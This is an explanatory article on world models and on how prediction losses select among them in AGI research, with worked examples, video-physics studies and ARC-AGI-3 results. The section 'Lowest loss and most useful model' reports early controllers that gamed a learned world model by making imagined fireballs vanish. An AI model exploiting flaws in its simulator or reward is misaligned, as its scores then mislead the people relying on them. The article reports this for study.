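# Loss functions as a criterion for selecting world models in research on artificial general intelligence

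## World models, loss functions and how training chooses between models

A world model is the part of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that represents how its environment works and lets it predict what happens next. It may be a separate program, such as one that forecasts where a cup will go when a robot's arm pushes it, or a pattern spread across billions of numbers in a chatbot, with no clear boundary. Most modern AI systems acquire such models through training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside the system, called parameters, to reduce a loss, a single figure that measures how wrong the system's outputs are. Many world models could fit the same experience, and training chooses between them mainly by their loss. Researchers working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person, disagree about whether a loss that measures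 only prediction error selects the right model.

### Explicit and implicit world models

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it used for video generators, learned simulators and models of physical dynamics, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model can omit a great deal, just as a weather model can forecast rain without representing most of the air's behavior.

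An explicit world model is a separate component that takes the current state of the environment and a proposed action and predicts the next state. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, write this as s′ ∼ p(s′ | s, a), meaning that the next state s′ follows a probability distribution that depends on the current state s and the action a. In practice the true state is rarely available. A robot, for example, has camera images but no list of the objects in the room. An encoder network therefore compresses each observation into a vector of numbers, called the latent representation, and the world model predicts the next vector.

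An agent, meaning a system that acts, can use a world model to plan. A planner is the procedure that searches the model for actions expected to reach a goal. It runs several candidate sequences of actions through the model, where a mistake wastes only computing time. It then scores the imagined outcomes against the goal and selects the first action of the best sequence.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes implicit world models as capturing predictive regularities without offering a separate function that a planner could call. Large language models are the main example. They learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and nobody builds a simulator into them. But text is full of events, actions and consequences, as Zhu points out. To predict stories about dropped glasses well, a system may need something that works like a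 model of falling and breaking. In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says language models have "a very good world model" but researchers do not really understand how it works.

Whether a world model is explicit or implicit affects what a loss can measure. Engineers can test an explicit model by itself, comparing the next states it predicts with the actual ones. With an implicit model, they score the output text and have to infer what produced it.

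### Origins of the idea

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain uses small-scale models of reality to try out actions before taking them. Early AI planners used models that programmers wrote by hand as logical statements. *Business World Model* (2026) traces the history from both to the first learned world models, around 1990.

In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, paired two neural networks for reinforcement learning, which means training a system to act so as to gain more reward. A "model network" learned to predict the next inputs, including signals that he labelled pain and pleasure. A controller learned to choose actions that kept pain low, and used the model network to work out which changes to its own parameters would help. The model network was trained to minimise the gap between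 predicted and actual inputs, and the controller to minimise the gap between desired and actual pain and pleasure. Schmidhuber allowed that the model might be wrong, and cited Michael Jordan's observation that a model need not be perfect for the controller to improve. The phrase "world model" appeared the same year in the title of *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, in which Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) built such a model from interaction with an unknown environment and used it to plan.

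*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) brought the phrase "world model" back into fashion. Their agent learned a car-racing video game from raw images. A vision network compressed each frame into 32 numbers, and a memory network predicted the next 32 from the current ones and the action. A controller with only 867 parameters turned the output of both networks into steering, acceleration and braking. The vision and memory networks, with about 4.8 million parameters in total, made up the world model. They learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving and received no reward signal. Only the controller had access to the score. The full agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above both the 900 that counts as solving the game and the previous best of 838. A controller that used only the vision network averaged 632, so the ability to predict raised the score considerably.

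### How training picks a model

A loss function takes a model's output and the correct answer and returns a number, which is smaller when the two are closer. For a world model the correct answer is whatever the environment did next. Write f(s, a; θ) for the prediction of a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss on one prediction. Training looks for the θ that minimises

L(θ) = E[ ℓ( f(s, a; θ), s′ ) ]

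where E is the average over transitions (s, a, s′), each weighted by how often the data distribution produces it. Nobody has the whole distribution, so in practice the average runs over a finite training set.

Training usually lowers the loss by gradient descent, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose an object's position doubles at every step, and the model predicts the next position by multiplying the current one by a single parameter θ. The training set holds two transitions, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4, and the loss is the average squared error. With θ = 1, the predictions are off by 1 and by 2, so the loss is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The slope of the loss is −5, so a small increase in θ lowers the loss by about five times that increase. The computer moves θ against the slope by a fraction of the slope's size, here a tenth, which brings θ to 1.5 and the loss to 0.625. A second step brings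 θ to 1.75 and the loss to about 0.16, and further steps move θ closer to 2. Training a large network repeats this process with up to billions of parameters at once, usually on a small random batch of examples at each step.

The loss determines the choice of model less than the formula suggests, because it can only rank candidates and sometimes ranks them equal. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example from intelligence tests. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2k, which continues with 10, but it also fits 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which continues with 58. Both rules have zero loss on the four numbers, so the choice between them has to depend on something else. In a neural network, it depends on a combination of the data, the architecture and the optimiser.

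The training loss averages a model's errors over the collected data, so errors in situations the data don't cover add nothing to it. Ha and Schmidhuber collected their data from random play and warned that in harder environments an agent reaches some parts of the world only after it has learned to act well. Schmidhuber had described a worse version of this problem in 1990. When the model and controller learn at the same time, the controller can settle into repeating one action. The model may then predict that action's consequences perfectly but never receive an example of any other action.

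A network's architecture, or layout, determines which functions it can learn. A network that outputs only one best guess cannot represent both possibilities when a video-game monster may or may not shoot. Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network could because it output several possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

The remaining factor is the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. Gradient descent can stall in a local minimum, a point from which every small step raises the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. Schmidhuber listed this among the limitations of his method and did not offer a solution. Where many parameter settings share the same low loss, the starting point and step size also affect which one training finds. The checklist that Xing and colleagues give for building a world model covers data, representation, architecture, objective and use,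 and it should also include the optimiser.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) concludes from the No Free Lunch theorem that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions about it. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from the same data in one way rather than another.

### Three uses of a loss

Researchers put losses to three different uses, and a loss that suits one may be poor at another.

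As a training signal, the loss guides gradient descent from one batch to the next. It has to take little compute, and it has to change smoothly with the parameters so that there is a gradient to follow. Many things people want from a world model don't meet these requirements, which is one reason prediction error is so popular.

A loss can also help researchers choose between finished models. They compute it on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training and used only for measurement. Held-out data can reveal that a model has memorised its training set, and a fifth number would distinguish the two number rules above in the same way. They do not show how a model handles situations that appear in neither set. Choosing between finished models does not require a slope, so researchers can also use rules other than a loss. Any rule for preferring one world model to another, during or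 after training, is a selection criterion, and prediction loss is the most common one.

By far the most ambitious of the three uses is to treat held-out loss as a measure of progress towards general intelligence, so that a lower loss in each new generation of systems counts as a step closer. Chollet observes that people who optimise for a single metric often end up taking shortcuts on everything it doesn't measure. Researchers disagree about whether prediction loss leaves out anything that matters, and the answer depends on what general intelligence is taken to mean.

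### What "general intelligence" means

Legg and Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, boiled down a large collection of earlier definitions to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it earns reward in chess and almost nowhere else. No computer can calculate K exactly, so the formula is usable as a definition but not directly as a test.

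Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what its designers built in, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He does not measure skill alone because a system with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge can perform superbly at a task without being able to adapt to new ones. Likewise, a fall in loss that comes only from a larger training set does not count as greater intelligence under Chollet's definition, though it does under Legg and Hutter's if the agent goes on to earn more reward.

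Neither definition is generally accepted. Chollet does not claim to give the "one true" definition, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale in favour of comparison with humans. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's focus on decisions but objects to their reliance on Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses on which their weighting is based. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) criticise both definitions. They argue that no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment, and that a standard drawn from human abilities is not general, because humans are specialists too. They would drop the word "general" and measure how fast a system adapts. Despite these disagreements, the researchers share the view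 that an agent worth calling general has to cope with many tasks, including tasks its designers did not have in mind.

### Lowest loss and most useful model

Zhu defines the aim of such an agent as maximizing expected reward, averaged over environments and tasks. Prediction loss is instead averaged over the transitions in a data set, so reducing it does not always increase the expected reward. Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem twice.

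In the first case, the vision network trained on a loss that compared its reconstruction of each frame with the original, pixel by pixel. In a shooting game, it reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which was irrelevant to survival. In the racing game, it failed to reproduce road tiles, which the agent drives over to earn points.

The other case concerns errors that seem rare until an agent acts on the model. In the shooting game, where the agent has to dodge fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the world model's imagined version. Some early controllers learned to move in a way that made imagined fireballs vanish, which does not work in the real game. The memory network was wrong about situations that random play had seldom produced, so these errors had added little to its loss, but controllers trained for a high score found and exploited them. Ha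 and Schmidhuber responded by adding randomness to the imagined game through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.10, which makes the imagined game almost deterministic, the monsters stopped firing. The controller lasted 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the imagined game but only 193 in the real one, slightly worse than random play at 210. At 1.15 it lasted 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one, where 750 counts as a solution. At 1.00, which leaves the probabilities as training on the prediction loss had set them, it lasted 868 steps in the real game. Individual trials varied by more than 500 steps either way, so the advantage of 1.15 over 1.00 is only suggestive, but the failure at 0.10 is much harder to attribute to chance.

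An agent with a single task could avoid the problem with the tiles. Legg and Hutter note that a model can miss much of its environment and still be optimal, provided that what it misses does not affect reward. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training the vision network together with a predictor of reward, so that it keeps what the task needs, but they add that the network may then be useless for other tasks. A general agent faces many tasks, and a detail that is irrelevant to one may matter in another, which is a reason to predict everything. Yet a network of limited size cannot keep everything, and if it is trained with a loss that ignores goals, it will sometimes discard details that a task needs. The question is therefore when the world model with the lowest prediction loss is also the one that serves a general agent best, and what should supplement or replace that loss when it is not.

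## What a prediction loss rewards and what it ignores

Most world models train on one of two losses. Language models use cross-entropy, which scores the probabilities a model assigns to what might come next. Models that predict images or physical quantities usually use squared error, which scores how far a predicted number is from the observed one. The prediction that minimizes each loss can be worked out exactly, and the two predictions differ when the future is uncertain. Both losses weigh errors in ways that have little to do with how much the errors matter to anyone.

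### Cross-entropy and the true distribution

A model reads some text and assigns a probability q(x) to each possible next token x. When the next token arrives, the model's loss is −log q(x), called the token's surprisal. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes cross-entropy as the average surprisal. The loss is zero if the model gave the token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

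Let p(x) be the true probability that x follows this text. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The first part is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on q, so training cannot change it. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which is never negative. Since log z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0. The divergence is −Σ p log(q/p), so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q = p. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the true probabilities given the text so far.

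Much of the case for prediction rests on this strong result, but "true" here means true of the data. If nine in ten texts on a subject repeat a myth, the best prediction assigns the myth a probability of 90%.

### Squared error and the average future

Squared error has a different minimum. If y is the quantity to predict and c is the model's guess, then

E[(y − c)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − c)²

The variance does not depend on the guess, and the remaining term is zero when c equals the mean of y. The best guess is therefore the average of the possible futures, even if that average never happens.

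A ball at the top of a ridge will roll left or right with equal probability. In the next frame, it will cover 20 pixels on one side, each with brightness 1 against a background of 0. If a model draws the ball on the left, it is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong about 40 pixels, 20 where it drew the ball and 20 where the ball went, so its expected squared error is 20. If it instead draws a half-bright ball on both sides, all 40 pixels are always off by 0.5, for a total squared error of 40 × 0.25 = 10. The blurred picture has half the expected error of a sharp one, although no real frame looks like it. A model trained with cross-entropy to assign probabilities to the two outcomes would give each a probability of 0.5 without blending them.

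Engineers cannot switch video models to cross-entropy over whole frames, because there are too many possible frames to list. One compromise is Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network, which output several weighted possibilities. Another is the diffusion model, the type that produces most of today's generated video. In training, a network receives a real video mixed with random noise and learns under squared error to recover the original. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. At each step the ideal output is still an average, but only over the videos compatible with the partly denoised one. As more noise is removed, fewer videos remain compatible, until the output is a single sharp video.

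Predicting one sharp future gives a larger squared error than predicting the average of the possible futures. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives and measures the ratio. In theory, a future drawn at random has twice the expected squared error of the mean, as in the example of the ball. In one of the paper's models, generating a prediction in one to three steps gave 1.1 to 1.5 times the minimum error possible given the inputs, while four to 40 steps gave 2.0 to 2.4 times. The paper recommends few steps for a swinging lamp, whose future is nearly determined, but using few steps for a ball on a ridge would blur the prediction again.

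### Frequency, area and importance

Both losses are averages, so an error counts in proportion to how often it occurs and how much of the observation it covers.

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.50 on a group of common tokens that make up 10% of the text, and further training raises this to 0.51. The average loss falls by 0.1 × ln(0.51/0.50), or about 0.002 nats per token. Now suppose the model improves from 0.50 to 0.99 on something that accounts for one token in 10,000, such as the word in a medical report that names a rare and dangerous drug reaction. The average loss falls by 0.0001 × ln(0.99/0.50), or about 0.00007 nats per token, which is about 1/29 of the reduction from the small improvement on common tokens.

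The logarithm partly corrects for this when a model is badly wrong. If the model had given the drug reaction a probability of one in a billion, raising it to 0.50 would reduce the loss by about 0.002 nats, as much as the improvement on common tokens. Cross-entropy therefore penalises a model heavily for nearly ruling out something that does happen, and rewards it little for raising the probability of an outcome that was already plausible.

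Squared error weights the parts of an image by their area and contrast. For example, suppose a camera films a ball in front of a tree whose swaying leaves fill 5,000 pixels. One model predicts the leaves with a squared error of 0.02 per pixel but puts the 20-pixel ball in the wrong place, so its total error is 140, with 100 from the leaves and 40 from the ball. Another model predicts the ball perfectly and the leaves with an error of 0.04 per pixel, for a total of 200. Training on this loss selects the model that misplaces the ball, though a robot that has to catch the ball needs the other one. A model that cannot predict where the ball is can even reduce its error on the ball from 40 to 20 by leaving it out.

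None of this affects a model that can reach the minimum loss, because such a model is correct about the leaves, the ball and the rare reaction. In practice, a model's size, data or training time always falls short, and the weights determine what the model predicts less accurately as a result. Engineers can change the weights by hand. Li and colleagues gave the foreground of their videos a weight of 0.7 and the background 0.3, which works when someone already knows which part of the picture is important. Other researchers compute the loss on abstract representations instead of pixels, or count only the errors that would mislead a planner.

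Current video generators show something like the rare-event problem. For *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 clips of real accidents and mistakes and cut each one at the moment the accident became unavoidable. In one, a child running along a sidewalk has just begun to stumble. Without further help, video models tended to continue the clips by returning to routine action. Their continuations came closer to the real outcome when the prompt included a forecast of the accident, which a separate AI system had inferred from the same opening frames. So the generators could depict the accident but tended not to without the forecast, even though the accident was almost certain by then. This fits a loss that gives rare events little weight, but Peddi and colleagues did not retrain the generators, so the cause could also be how the generators' makers filtered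 the training videos.

### Do video models learn the laws of motion?

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested what such training learns by building a two-dimensional simulator with known laws. They used it to make videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a parabola. They trained diffusion models with 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million videos, starting from scratch so that no outside data could affect the results. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and had to generate the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' velocities in the generated video.

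Within the range of speeds and sizes in the training data, the models were almost perfectly accurate. For constant motion, the largest model had a velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error produced by the measuring method alone. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. There is no reason to expect a prediction loss to correct this, because adding videos from the same range still gives no weight to errors outside it.

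The models imitated the nearest training examples instead of extrapolating. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on videos of fast balls, half of them mirrored so that balls moved in both directions. Given a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it reverse, apparently because a mirrored training video was the closest match. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball, and all 1,400 tests of this kind had the same result. Similarity in color mattered most, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

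The model did much better on new combinations of familiar things. Each scene combined four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which fell and collided. When the training set covered 6 combinations, people judged 67% of the generated videos of unseen combinations physically abnormal. The figure fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement, but Kang and colleagues recommend variety over volume.

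Li and colleagues reported a more favourable result in November 2026. They took six video generators pretrained on large video collections and adapted them to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The adaptation used 5,206 simulated videos and a loss related to the diffusion loss, with no term for physics. They then tested whether the models reproduced a subtle law, that a pendulum's period grows as it swings wider, by 7.1% between 10° and 60°. This effect accounts for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, and most of it comes from the 1% of training windows with swings beyond 45°. Yet five of the six models reproduced it when given two seconds of true motion to start from.

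A model can therefore learn a pattern that accounts for only a small share of the loss, but the pattern's form also seems to matter. In an extension of the study, a block rocked on the floor and lost speed at each impact. In the generated videos, the drop in speed was only 31% of the true drop, even though the model's compressed representation had preserved the impact. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because the pendulum's slowing affects every swing, whereas an impact is over almost at once.

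Two models trained from scratch on the same lamp videos had only about half the trajectory error of Wan, the best adapted generator, on validation cases, so they were better by the usual standard. The researchers then showed lamps shorter or longer than any in training and inferred from the motion what length each model was in effect using. The inferred length moved beyond the training range in the right direction in all 36 tests for Wan, but in only 14 to 18 for the models trained from scratch. When the scene held three hanging objects instead of one, Wan kept them apart, while the other two models merged them into a single object in the middle, where the object had been in every training video.

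Differences in training data partly reconcile the studies. The models that Kang and colleagues trained from scratch imitated the nearest training case, and Li and colleagues found similar limits in the models they trained from scratch. The generators that did extrapolate had first learned from far broader video, also by prediction. Narrow training data is therefore a more likely cause of the failures than the loss itself, and a low error on data like the training set can lead researchers to select the wrong model. The extrapolation was modest, though, since the test lamps differed from the nearest training length by only 14% to 17%.

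Some failures that look like poor physics occur because a network of fixed depth cannot compute the prediction that minimizes the loss, even though that prediction is correct. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on videos of five balls bouncing in a box, where each collision changes the ones that follow. Accuracy fell as the chain of collisions grew longer, but it stayed level for a single ball over videos of the same length. Raising the number of noise-removal steps from 50 to 200 did not consistently help, but generating the video frame by frame did, and so did using a deeper network. They also proved why extra steps should not help: in a deterministic world, a network at the exact minimum of the loss could recover the whole future in one pass, so the steps add no computation that the network lacks.

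### The chess argument

A more sweeping objection is that minimum loss is the wrong target even for a model that could reach it. The LessWrong post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* illustrates this with an AI system that is meant to beat any human at chess and is trained to predict the next move in every recorded game. The records include amateurs as well as grandmasters, so the system has to learn poor play along with good play. It even has to learn that an opening was popular in the 1960s and not in the 1990s. The post puts all recorded games at several gigabytes and the chess program Stockfish at 3 to 4 megabytes, and concludes that at least 99.9% of the information is irrelevant to winning. The waste would be worse in other domains, because chess notation already leaves out details such as the players' coughs and the material of the pieces. A system of limited size that stores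 so many irrelevant patterns would have little capacity left for useful ones. The post therefore predicts that any better approach will score worse than conventional models on prediction loss.

Prediction loss rewards a model for matching how often players make bad moves as well as good ones. Suppose that in some position 60% of recorded players make the strong move, 25% make a tempting blunder and 15% make some other move. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.94 nats. A model that assigns 0.99 to the strong move and splits the rest evenly between the other two outcomes has an expected loss of 2.13 nats, so selection by prediction loss would reject it even though it plays better.

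The comparison of file sizes is much weaker. Much of that data records which of several plausible moves a player chose. These choices contribute to the entropy term, which no model can reduce, so storing them does not help a predictor on new games. Good and bad play also share many patterns, since both depend on the rules, the value of the pieces and the threats on the board. And Stockfish gets much of its strength from searching huge numbers of positions during play, which its file size does not reflect.

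Capacity is also less scarce than the argument requires. At one byte per parameter, the 14-billion-parameter language model in Greene's compression tests takes up 14 gigabytes, more than the chess records, and the leading models are far larger. The post uses the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that a general system must do worse at any one task than a specialised one. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including worlds of pure noise, whereas real tasks share structure, so what a model learns from one can help with another.

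A model that has stored both kinds of play can also be steered toward one of them, because cross-entropy rewards the correct probabilities given the context, and the context may include who is playing. After a header that names two grandmasters, the best prediction is a grandmaster's move. The post acknowledges this, saying that a language model may play its best only if told to pretend to be Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Steering is limited, because no record shows how a player stronger than everyone in the data would move. To go beyond that limit, developers use post-training, rewarding the model for winning or for correct answers. The author doubts that this can overcome the abstractions a model has already learned, at least when the reward comes from human ratings.

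### The forecast about novel games

The post makes the testable prediction that newer models will keep improving on traditional benchmarks, but that their performance on novel games at least as complex as chess will "barely improve". When a commenter pointed out that language models can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the author replied that similar problems might have been in the training data. Testing models on a game unlike anything in that data would rule out this explanation.

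ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that Chollet's ARC Prize organisation launched in March 2026, comes close to the test the author asked for. Each game shows the player a 64 × 64 grid of colors and a set of legal actions, but doesn't state the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions an AI system needs with the number people needed on their first try. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. The forecast looked right in the spring, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. One of the common failures it listed was that the models understood an action's local effect but had a false model of the game.

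By September, new results had cast doubt on the forecast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the same kind of setup.

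Part of the rise in scores came from the harness, the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved once it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% by placing it inside an agent system. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they reached 99% on the public games without changing any parameters. The low scores in the spring and summer therefore understated what the models could do because, as in the Magnus Carlsen example, an ability can be in the parameters and not appear until someone sets up the right conditions.

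The author could still defend the forecast as worded. ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite endings, and members of the public solve them without preparation, so they are probably simpler than chess. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called the Astra result impressive, but he thinks the key open question is how robust the ability is and expects many problems in open-ended tasks. The models also went through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so we can't tell from the scores what prediction alone would have achieved. The scores still count heavily against the stronger claim that a model first trained to predict everything will stay helpless in unfamiliar games.

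They also cast doubt on the reason given for that claim, which is that such models cannot tell which details are worth keeping. In its notes on one game, Astra reduced thousands of colored cells to a line or two of improvised algebra, with the lengths of a few mechanisms, the coordinates of their controls and the order in which to use them. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. Although the pretraining loss had rewarded the model for predicting every detail of its data, the model could still leave out most of a game's details when it was trying to win.

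## The argument that good prediction is enough

Some researchers think a system that keeps getting better at prediction will acquire most of what general intelligence requires. Their argument starts from information theory, where predicting data and compressing it are the same task. It then draws on a mathematical model of a perfect predictor, the information text contains about the world, and experiments on the inner workings of trained networks.

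### Prediction as compression

Suppose a weather station reports each day as sun, cloud, rain or snow. Without any knowledge of the climate it needs two bits per day, because two binary digits distinguish four possibilities. If the sender and the receiver share a model that gives the four a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, they can save space with arithmetic coding, which turns a whole message into one number between 0 and 1. They divide that interval in proportion to the probabilities, so sun takes 0 to 0.5, cloud 0.5 to 0.75, rain 0.75 to 0.875 and snow the rest. The first day's weather selects one part, which they divide in the same proportions for the second day, and so on. The message "sun, cloud, sun, rain" works out like this:

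| Day | Weather | Probability | Cost in bits | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sun | 1/2 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | cloud | 1/4 | 2 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 3 | sun | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 4 | rain | 1/8 | 3 | 0.296875 to 0.3046875 |

The last interval's width is the product of the four probabilities, 1/128. The interval contains exactly the numbers whose binary digits begin 0100110, so the sender transmits those seven digits. The receiver sees that the number lies in the half for sun, then in the part of that half for cloud, and continues in this way to recover the message. An event with probability p multiplies the interval's width by p, so encoding it takes −log₂ p bits.

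A worse model produces longer messages. A model that gives all four kinds of weather the same probability needs 8 bits for these four days, and one with the probabilities in reverse order needs 11. If the climate follows the first model, the three models use an average of 1.75, 2 and 2.625 bits per day. The first figure is the entropy of the weather, and the amount by which each of the others exceeds it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for that model.

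A language model's probabilities change with every token and are rarely powers of two, but the same procedure still works and wastes only a bit or two over a whole text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that the length of the compressed text is then the model's total cross-entropy on it. Training a language model in the usual way therefore also trains a compressor. This matters for intelligence because data can be shortened only by finding regularities in them, whether in spelling, grammar or the behavior of falling objects.

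### Solomonoff's perfect predictor

Compression also suggests how to choose between rules that fit the data equally well, as 2k and the long polynomial both fit 2, 4, 6, 8. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed keeping every rule that fits and giving the simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter explain the method in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Imagine choosing a computer program at random by flipping a coin for each of its bits. The probability that its output begins with the data x is

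M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. To get the probability that the symbol a comes next, divide M(xa) by M(x).

Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, a 10-bit program that continues with 1 and a 13-bit program that continues with 0. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so Solomonoff's method gives 1 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit is 0, the method discards the shorter program because it no longer fits the data. Likewise, if the polynomial takes 20 more bits to write than 2k, the method makes 10 about a million times as probable as 58 as the next number.

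The method's total error has a limit. Let μ be the probability distribution that really generates the data, and K(μ) the length of its shortest program, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. That program is among those the method weighs, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), apart from a constant factor. Taking logarithms, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most about K(μ) more bits to encode the data than a predictor that had known μ all along, however long the data run. It follows that

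Σₜ E[ Σₐ ( M(a | past) − μ(a | past) )² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + constant

The sums run over all time steps t and all possible next symbols a, and E is the average over the sequences that μ generates. For a stream of binary digits from a process with a 1,000-bit description, the right side is about 693 plus the constant. A probability that is wrong by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the left side. Ignoring the constant, the predictor will be that wrong fewer than 1,400 times on average, even if the stream never ends.

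The bound assumes that a computer program, with a source of random numbers if necessary, could generate the data with the right probabilities. It does not require the observations to be independent or the world to stay the same, although a world whose rules change has a longer description, so the bound allows more errors. Changing the programming language also changes program lengths, which shifts K(μ) by a constant, and researchers disagree about whether to prefer short programs at all. Still, the theorem is a powerful argument for prediction, because a learner that weighs programs by their predictions eventually picks up any pattern a program can express and needs no separate faculty for discovering objects, causes or laws of nature.

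### AIXI adds a planner and a reward

Even with a perfect predictor, choosing an action also requires knowing the loss from each possible outcome. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a test that puts a patient's probability of cancer at 10%. If missing a cancer has a loss of 1 and treating a healthy person has a loss of 0.01, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for treatment and 0.1 for doing nothing, so the doctor should treat. If unnecessary treatment had a loss of 0.5 instead, the same forecast would give treatment an expected loss of 0.45, and the doctor should wait.

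Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI combines prediction with a way to choose actions. It receives a reward signal along with its observations, and it considers every program that fits its history of actions, observations and rewards. For each way of acting, it calculates the total reward that each program implies, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest weighted total. Rathmanner and Hutter note that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's definition. This result is partly built into the definition, which weights environments by simplicity in the same way that AIXI does.

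Even in AIXI, the theory most favorable to this argument, an agent needs a planner and a reward as well as a predictor. The theory does support the weaker claim that, once the predictor is good enough, the agent needs no knowledge of how the world works beyond what the predictor supplies. But AIXI's predictor has to forecast the consequences of the agent's own actions, and it learns to do so from a history in which the agent acts, which a model trained only on text does not have.

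### Finite learners and compression contests

No computer can run Solomonoff's method in full, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever print the data. Rathmanner and Hutter regard it as a "gold standard" to approximate, much as chess programs approximate a search of the complete game tree. One approximation adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which excludes programs that never finish. Another, context tree weighting, averages efficiently over a large family of simple predictors. Researchers have combined it with a planner to build a working but much reduced version of AIXI.

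However, the guarantee does not extend to approximations. Gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of weighing every program, and Solomonoff's theorem gives no reason to expect that it will find the program that generated the data. The bound may also be too loose to help. If the process that produces the internet's text takes trillions of bits to describe, even the ideal predictor could make more serious errors than the total number of predictions anyone will ever ask it for.

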